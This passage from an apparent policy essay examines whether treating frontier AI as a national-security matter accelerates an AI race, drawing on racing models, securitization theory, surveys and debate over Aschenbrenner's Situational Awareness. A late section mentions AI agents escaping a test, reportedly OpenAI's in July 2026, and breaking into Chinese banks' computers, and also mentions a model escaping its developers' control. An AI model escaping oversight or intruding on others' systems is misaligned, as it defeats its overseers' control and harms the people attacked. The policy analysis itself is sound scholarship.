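A security dilemma doesn't always lead to a race. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who thinks that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will respond, and that restraint or arms control is sometimes better. The choice depends largely on what a state gains by being ahead and how much it minds losing.

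### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these considerations into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner at 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of building a working AI and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

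Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. When the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own to just below s − d to win, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

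s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ d/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff is about 0.3 either way. If enmity rises to 1, losing is worth nothing to the follower, so it would take the gamble. The leader then has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, so that the follower could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions. The risk of disaster rises to 70 percent solely because the teams mind losing more, since neither team's ability has changed and the technology is no more dangerous.

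This gives premise 4 a plausible mechanism. If security framing persuades governments that a rival's success would mean subjugation, it raises enmity (e), which increases risk in the model. But enmity is an input to the model, so the model cannot show whether diplomatic talks raise or lower it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, all of which diplomats could attempt in a security forum.

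The model also leaves out the possibility that a team might stop, and it never lets a disaster be worse than a rival's victory by more than 1 − e. Later models differ a good deal on these points. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, and the paper argues that actors who see coming second as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows an uncontrolled superintelligence to be worse for a country than domination by its rival, and concludes that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Whether security framing accelerates racing therefore depends heavily on whether governments are more afraid of the rival or of losing control of AI. Threat framing that names an adversary directs their fear toward the rival, while a warning about loss of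 control, even an alarming one, could have the opposite effect.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. If so, the secrecy criticized in premise 3 might slow the race criticized in premise 4, which would complicate the objection.

Their detailed results are more mixed. The table below applies their formulas to two teams. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. The percentages are the overall chance of disaster.

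| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Classification does not produce this condition, because a government that classifies its test results still knows them. Secrecy therefore moves rivals from the last column to the one before it, which increases the risk, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on the row. A team that knows only its own capability takes chances when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is also weak. When both capabilities are public, even strong teams take chances if their capabilities are close.

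In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed one of the model's assumptions. In the original, the team with the higher score always wins, but in their version a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is extremely high, a tiny lead settles the race and the leader's safety level is again d/e. When it is low, luck matters more and cutting corners gains a team very little. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races it is safer, because rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. Officials who insist that a lead of a few months will decide everything are in effect claiming that decisiveness is high, and others who believe them have more reason to cut corners.

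Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the country had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, instead showed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that had fallen behind schedule.

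These stories are poor tests of the model, though they are suggestive. The missile example concerns how many weapons a country built, not how carefully it built them. Ignorance also cannot explain all of the buildup, because the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead and still went on to deploy more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

More recent work examines what would let rivals slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore calm rivals who are determined to win but hinder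 those who would prefer to slow down. Racing may in turn encourage secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts.

### Race rhetoric and policy

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race as a danger separate from the race itself. They worried that either could encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation.

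Three years later Scharre argued there was no AI arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivals are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 percent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Those figures are out of date, but the definition is still useful because it distinguishes a military buildup from an expensive commercial contest.

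Scharre nevertheless feared that belief in a race would lead armed forces to skip tests. He described the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the example shows that haste can be dangerous even when a foreign rival isn't the cause.

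In American politics, the idea of an AI race with China has become an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. A year earlier, according to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes.

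*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that deregulation would not secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Regulation may also slow development less than its opponents claim. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulating AI means losing the race, though it does not prove that the rules helped those companies.

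Security framing can slow companies down as well as speed them up. A June 2026 Commerce Department directive took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In both cases, officials acted because they saw the models as security risks. An objector can reply that these interventions were brief and unpredictable, but they did slow the companies down.

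For premise 4 to hold between countries, American rhetoric would also have to affect what China does. Palladium's article describes a loop in which each side's alarm justifies the other's, and mentions the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that China announced in May 2024. That fund followed American export controls on chips and was China's third in a decade, so it is weak evidence of the effect of rhetoric. A more direct example, reported in Transformer, comes from Samm Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it describes the harm that objectors fear.

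Beijing does not seem to have adopted Washington's idea of the race, at least in public. Transformer reports that AI+, China's main AI plan, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. The plan is mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

### Whether race messages change minds

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read a short news article:

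- One article called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

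The nationalist article made little difference. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. An appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, finds that the articles did not affect how many people answered "don't know", so a change in the number of those answers does not explain the result.

A call to beat China did not make people more eager to race, but this is limited evidence against premise 4 because Zhang and Dafoe had already told every respondent, including those who read no article, that a race was beginning. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an argument to the race story, not the effect of the story itself. It is also hard to say why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since the two articles differed in both speaker and appeal.

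A newer experiment on behavior, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that falling behind led participants to develop AI less safely. If that carries over to real developers, telling a country that it is losing may be more dangerous than telling it that it is competing. Many Americans already believe the United States is losing. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was.

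Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters ask them to choose between leading and safety, most choose safety. Pew found that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) had found stronger support on a different scale, with 72 percent rating American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar ranking from another poll, but a coalition of artists' groups paid for that poll, so its wording deserves some suspicion.

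This preference extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States, in which people chose between ways of regulating AI. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. In securitization theory's terms, the public is an audience that has accepted only part of the race story. Lobbyists and officials may not need the public's agreement, since most decisions about AI are made without a public vote.

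### The commercial race

Many people think that AI companies race mainly for customers and investors, and that security language has little effect on the race. Spending figures support this view. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centers for AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses, while the Pentagon's figure includes drones as well as software and leaves out classified intelligence programs and other governments' spending. Even so, the companies' figure is more than 35 times larger.

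If commercial competition drives the race, keeping frontier AI out of security talks will do little to slow it. A company that fears losing users to a competitor has a reason to shorten its tests whether or not diplomats discuss AI. The model by Armstrong and colleagues applies to companies as well as countries, and the risk of disaster in it usually rises as more teams enter. With enmity and maximum capability both set to 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of the same resources into speed.

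Commercial and security motives overlap, however. Transformer traces how companies have used fear of China to ask for things that help them grow. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited China to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. In 2017 its future chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

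Security framing probably speeds up the commercial race, chiefly by removing obstacles such as safety laws and planning rules. The size of the effect is uncertain because investors would have invested heavily in AI anyway. The effect also comes almost entirely through domestic lobbying. A meeting of arms control officials could give lobbyists in Washington another argument, but they already have many.

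### A Manhattan Project for AI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of relations with China, went further than the lobbyists. In November 2024 its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and high priority for AI in the defense supply system. The commission can only recommend, but this is the best example of premise 4 because a body with a security mandate explicitly proposed a race.

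The historical comparison should have made the commission more cautious. Fear of a German bomb drove the original Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued to its first test in July, so a program that starts because of a rival can continue after the rival drops out. Hatz adds that Soviet spies defeated the project's secrecy, which physicists such as Edward Teller could hardly have prevented by working faster.

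An American program might also create the competitor it was meant to beat. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If China's leaders mainly want to use AI across the economy, an American crash program would give them a strong reason to reconsider that priority.

A defender could answer that a national project would replace several competing companies with one team, which ought to reduce the pressure to cut corners. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater hostility between two governments can cancel the whole benefit of having fewer teams. With a maximum capability of 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 67 percent both for five companies with a moderate enmity of 0.5 and for two national programs with an enmity of 1.

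### Deterrence as a restraint on racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an AI Manhattan Project, partly because they expected China to sabotage it. Their alternative was deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to respond with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bomb its data centers.

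This proposal is plainly a security framing, and a frightening one, but it is meant to restrain the race. A state gains less from rushing ahead if its rivals will destroy whatever it builds. The proposal therefore counts against any simple rule that treating AI as a security matter makes states race.

The main objection is that nobody knows when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Nuclear deterrence usually concerns an attack that both sides would recognize, whereas AI development is gradual and much of it is invisible from outside. A government might bomb an ordinary commercial data center by mistake, or wait until sabotage was no longer possible. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to hide their data centers and finish the work sooner. To reduce these dangers, rivals would at least have to tell each other which projects they would attack, which would be hard to do without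 discussing frontier AI in a security forum.

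## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Models of racing suggest that governments hurry when they fear a rival and may stop when they fear losing control of AI. These fears also have different referent objects. A government that fears its rival wants to protect the nation, whereas one that fears losing control of AI has reason to protect everyone, including the rival's citizens.

This suggests a more refined securitization objection, that the harm comes from securitizing AI in the name of the nation. Someone who holds this view can believe that frontier AI is extremely dangerous and support drastic measures, such as an international ban on the largest training runs. They worry that under a strategic stability agenda, delegates would represent countries that threaten each other.

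### Security above the nation

The Copenhagen School originally expected most securitization to happen among states and similar groups. States easily come to see each other as threats, while people who speak for all of humanity struggle to find an audience. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) asked whether their school had missed securitization at a larger scale. They used the term macrosecuritization for securitization whose referent object is larger than a nation or a region. It can also absorb smaller security issues, as when Cold War governments treated local unrest as part of a worldwide struggle over communism.

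Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, lists the four examples of macrosecuritization that Buzan and Wæver proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terror. Two of these had human enemies, so a larger referent object (the thing to be protected) does not guarantee cooperation. During the Cold War, Western governments justified building thousands of nuclear warheads partly by saying they were defending the free world. The refined objection therefore needs a macrosecuritization in which the referent object is humanity and the threat is a physical danger to everyone.

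Vuori points out that appeals to protect humanity have a practical weakness, because most countries have laws giving officials extra powers in a national emergency, whereas declaring a global emergency mostly just acknowledges that a threat is serious. Less ambitious appeals may also work better. Vuori finds that campaigners for the treaty banning nuclear weapons got further by emphasizing harm to individual people than others had by warning about the end of civilization, though no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

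### Sears on why great powers fail

The political scientist Nathan Sears supplied most of the theory behind the refined objection. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argued that security policy should aim at the survival of humanity, and that thinking in terms of national security could worsen threats to it. In his doctoral dissertation, finished shortly before he died in 2023, Sears asked why great powers have agreed that some dangers threaten everyone and call for extraordinary action, but have not agreed about others that look just as serious. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute from a fellow researcher at Cambridge, Belfield (2023) gives nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as examples of agreement, and climate change, biodiversity loss and AI as examples of failure to agree.

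Sears's explanation is that two accounts of security compete for the attention of great powers. In one, humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is in danger from its rivals and must become stronger. Three conditions influence which of them prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what their interests are
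- what political leaders believe about the threats.

When these conditions favor the national account, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

The dissertation tests this on three cases, beginning with attempts between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", and proposed an international authority over all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed, even though Baruch had used the language of human survival. Sears's conditions were all unfavorable. The United States had a monopoly that the Soviet Union was working to break, the scientists who favored international control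 were losing influence to the military, and neither government trusted the other.

The second case, the Biological Weapons Convention, went better. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and by 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban them. By then their nuclear forces were roughly equal, so neither needed biological weapons to keep up with the other. Sears counts the convention as a success, but Belfield doubts this because the Soviet Union cheated. It went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the program.

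Sears judges the third case, AI since 2014, to be a failure. Well-known scientists warned that advanced AI might endanger humanity, but the great powers mostly treated it as a source of national strength. Sears finished his work before AI became a regular subject of diplomacy, but later events broadly fit his verdict. At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States answered warnings about frontier AI by rejecting a pause.

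Sears's theory describes these cases well but is harder to use as advice, partly because he defines macrosecuritization failure to include the lack of a response "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This makes failure bad for humanity by definition, but the claim that national framing caused it still needs evidence. By the same definition, a convention that one superpower secretly ignored is at best a partial success.

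The other difficulty is that rivalry could cause both the national framing and the failure of negotiations. If the balance of power and leaders' beliefs largely decide which framing prevails, diplomats cannot change the result much by talking about humanity instead of the nation, as Baruch's experience suggests.

### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Sears's argument and examines both why states built nuclear weapons and why the weapons still exist. In the 1940s people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's future. President Truman was only half persuaded that it did, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had organized their armed forces and alliances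 around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become very difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do.

The article adds that deterrence appears to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. To see why governments accept this, suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. A president who serves for four years has about a 96 percent chance of leaving office without a nuclear war, but over a century the chance of war is about 63 percent. Each generation gets most of the benefits of deterrence and passes much of the risk to later generations, which face the same temptation.

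The article suggests more tentatively that AI could follow this pattern. A company may judge that its next model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and will earn a lot of money. It may be right about that model, but if it keeps making the same judgment about later models, the small risks could add up to a large one.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, describes a similar dilemma in international rules for technology. Early on, uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent states from agreeing on strict rules. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then society depends on the technology. Governments therefore have a reason to start talking about frontier AI before they are sure how dangerous it is. Objectors also have a reason to care how the talks begin, since a forum that starts by comparing national strength may become as hard to change as the weapons programs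 were.

### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. It became the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a matter of American national security. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He argued that whoever had it would gain a decisive military advantage, possibly even over countries with nuclear weapons. He thought that private companies could not keep such a system from Chinese spies and that the US government would and should take charge through an effort he called "the Project".

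Aschenbrenner thought American power was the best protection against the danger to humanity. A lead of one or two years, he wrote, would give the United States "a reasonable margin to get safety right". It could, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A lead of only two months would leave no time for this. He also wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference, and in return would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence.

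Critics on AI safety forums soon used Sears's theory to criticize the essay, noting that it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Word counts are a crude measure, but the essay clearly treats a rival state that gets hold of AI as the main threat and AI itself as secondary. The scenario that most worried Aschenbrenner was that China or another adversary might steal the weights of an AI system able to do AI research.

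The critics mainly complained that the essay helps to create the world it predicts. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be enormously expensive. If so, perhaps only a government convinced that its survival was at stake would pay for it, and persuading governments of that danger would bring superintelligence closer. The critics also doubted that the United States would use a lead to slow down, because officials who had spent years treating supremacy as a condition of survival would find reasons to keep going, as American officials did with the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat.

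They also argued from Aschenbrenner's own premises that if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, China would have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished building it. Both countries might then prefer to agree not to build it. Such an agreement should be easier than Baruch's in one respect, because in 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to trust a country that already had the bomb. Neither side has superintelligence yet, so each would give up only the chance of getting it first. This is a good argument, but it becomes weaker as one side gets closer to superintelligence, and it doesn't explain how either country could be sure the other had stopped.

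One reader of the critique agreed that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause without seriously considering it, but replied that this did not show a pause would work, and still thought Aschenbrenner's strategy was more likely to be right. Another traced the disagreement to Aschenbrenner's confidence that researchers could solve alignment within months. For someone who expects alignment to take decades, a two-year lead would help very little and is not worth racing for.

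Several readers doubted that an appeal to humanity could win enough political support. One had become more sympathetic to Aschenbrenner because of opposition in Washington to any sensible action on AI, since national security officials might persuade Republicans who regarded AI safety as a left-wing cause. The main critic answered that pessimism about a humanity-wide response was no reason to support national securitization, which could also undermine more ordinary safety measures. The reader then asked what alternative remained, and nobody had a very satisfying answer. The same reader, however, expected outreach to security officials to lead more or less inevitably to an AI Manhattan Project, which is what the refined objection warns about.

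Events partly support the doubters. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, but his own order of June 2026 set up pre-release tests of frontier models. Concern for national security thus led to safety testing under an administration that had rejected a broader case for it. But the polls on safety and competition with China suggest that the readers may have underestimated the public.

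### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI through ordinary policy, but they do not think national securitization always works against humanity. Following Buzan and Wæver, they distinguish positive from negative links. The link is positive when states recognize the same danger, so that a measure protecting one country also helps the others, and negative when states define each other as the danger.

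Their clearest positive example is biological weapons. A government may worry that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and release it in one of the country's cities. It could require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully. Its only aim might be to protect its own citizens, but because pathogens spread across borders, these rules would make people everywhere safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that states have a common interest in preventing private groups from acquiring such power, even when they disagree about almost everything else.

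They also find that some rivalry can help. If the United States makes AI companies guard their model weights more closely so that China cannot copy them, terrorists and criminals will also find the weights harder to steal. The benefit is limited, because these groups can still download a less capable model that its developer has released openly. China might also respond to tighter American security by spending more on its own models, which would bring back the problem of racing.

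Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the Biological Weapons Convention also supports their side. In their account, states gave up their biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, which poorer countries could copy cheaply. Giving them up made America's enemies less likely to acquire them.

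This simplifies the chronology a little, since Britain had proposed its treaty the year before. Nixon also appealed to more than American interests, saying that mankind already had in its hands "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The convention can therefore serve as evidence both for Sears and for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. It probably succeeded as far as it did because protecting the nation and protecting humanity required the same decision, which was true only because the weapons were of little use to the United States. Frontier AI is very useful, so governments will find it much harder to give up.

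Soviet cheating is also a problem for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's claim that the American decision lowered the absolute risk of biological attack, because the Soviet program grew while the American one ended. The claim could still be true if the American example kept many other countries from starting programs, but that is hard to establish.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that the link can turn negative, most dangerously if a state bombs a rival's data centers to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. They conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the referent object than on how governments describe the threat and what they do about it. This seriously challenges the refined objection. A health ministry that wants to keep engineered viruses out of the country is protecting the nation, and it doesn't need a foreign enemy to justify that work.

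Other critics of Aschenbrenner similarly want governments to treat particular capabilities and practices as security issues, rather than all AI progress. Their example is the American reaction to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly in January 2025. Much of the alarm concerned DeepSeek's nationality. American officials could have asked whether any company, including American ones, should publish the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model.

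### Who speaks for humanity

The refined objection also assumes that securitizing AI for humanity's sake would be fairly safe. Hobson and Corry (2023) question this in *Existential security*, a response to Sears. Humanity has no government, so somebody has to decide what it needs, and a powerful state may present its own interests as everyone's. Governments have often justified wars and interventions as defending human life. Hobson and Corry also point to proposals for worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building a catastrophic technology.

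Vuori makes the related point that a government that persuades others to accept a worldwide threat also puts itself forward as their leader. The United States did this after the September 11 attacks, when it won broad support for a war on terror. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the exposure of torture later damaged its reputation, even among its allies.

An AI agreement could raise the same difficulty. The United States and China might announce that, to protect humanity, no other country may train a model above a certain size. This might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would also preserve their lead. India or Brazil could reasonably object that nobody had consulted them. Rita Floyd's conditions for just securitization would apply to such a ban as much as to one imposed to protect the nation.

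### What a strategic stability forum protects

Strategic stability talks usually involve two nations that threaten each other. Each delegation wants its country's nuclear forces to survive an attack, and neither expects the other to stop being a rival. But both want to avoid a war neither has chosen, and most of what they can agree on comes from this shared interest.

Belfield's tribute mentions that he would have liked to discuss the control of ballistic missile defenses with Sears. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty strictly limiting these defenses. A country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first, so each side agreed to remain vulnerable. The delegates to these arms control talks were protecting their own nations, but the treaty also made a catastrophe for everyone less likely. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The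 treaty shows that a security forum can produce restraint even when its participants aim to protect their own nations, at least when the rivals are roughly equal and can check on each other.

Some writers want to make the shared interest the basis of the whole relationship. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, proposes a "common security" arrangement among the great powers. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme popularized the idea in 1982, arguing that nuclear rivals could be safe only together. Under this approach, delegates would still represent nations, but they would treat the other side's insecurity as a problem for their own side.

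How well this would work for frontier AI depends on the issue. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and break into the computers of Chinese banks. Neither government ordered the attack, and both want the agents stopped. The United States can tell China where the agents came from and how to shut them down, and China can report where they have spread. In a security forum, American officials could also assure China that the United States is not attacking it, which could help both sides treat the danger as shared.

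National habits of secrecy could still get in the way. American officials might not want to reveal how the agents got in, because their own intelligence services could use the same method. Chinese officials might suspect that the accident was a cover story. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. But by September, governments working through the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the Soviet Union joined. Even a secretive state can evidently promise more openness when faced with a visible danger that crosses borders.

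By contrast, a military lead is itself a danger to the rival nation. Suppose an American AI system learns to find Chinese missile submarines, which China relies on to survive a first strike. An appeal to humanity would do little to reassure Beijing, which would want either a similar system or a limit on the American one. Delegates would have to speak for their nations, as they did in 1972. The refined objection has less force here because the submarines and the system that hunts them already belong to armed forces, whether or not diplomats discuss them.

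Talks about AI incidents are hard to keep separate from talks about military strength, because the same general-purpose model can be involved in both. If American officials warn China that a new model has escaped its developers' control, they also reveal that an American company has built something very capable. China may respond by tightening its own safeguards or by trying to catch up. Governments cannot prevent a defense ministry from drawing its own conclusions, but they could make tighter safeguards more likely by limiting incident talks to what happened and how to contain it, and by leaving comparisons of military strength to other meetings.

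## Whether states already treat frontier AI as a security matter

Governments can keep talks about AI accidents separate from talks about military strength only if they still see these as different issues. Defenders of security talks suspect that governments no longer do. Step (a) of their reply is that states already treat frontier AI as a security matter, and they infer that another security forum would do little further harm. The evidence on step (a) includes what officials say and what they do, which do not always match.

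### How American officials describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells marked passages in their 25 American texts with 30 labels, such as "militarization" and "regulation", and counted how often they used each. The counts differed greatly between a 2019 interim report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

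| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report (2019) | Executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. "Risk" was the most common code in Biden's order, at 42.24 percent. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service focused more on the military than either, with 43.7 percent of its codings under "militarization". Two of the 25 texts did not present AI as a danger. One was a 2024 statement by Secretary of State Antony Blinken at an event on sustainable development.

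Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the differences come largely from the institutions, since defense and security bodies look for adversaries while other departments look for risks to manage. They also considered whether political party explained the differences. Most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term, but his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies treated security as a secondary consequence, much as Biden's did. They had too few documents to separate the two explanations.

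These figures are good evidence that the American government had no single view of AI, but poor evidence of how common the security view was. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and such a search will mostly find documents about danger. The codes also reflect a document's subject, not just its attitude. The Congressional Research Service report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, would almost certainly have discussed the armed forces whatever attitude it took. And the texts stop in 2024, before most of the conduct that defenders of talks now cite.

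### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Guo and Zhang built a network of words, linking two words if they often appeared within 15 words of each other, and scored each link. A score of 0 means that two words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

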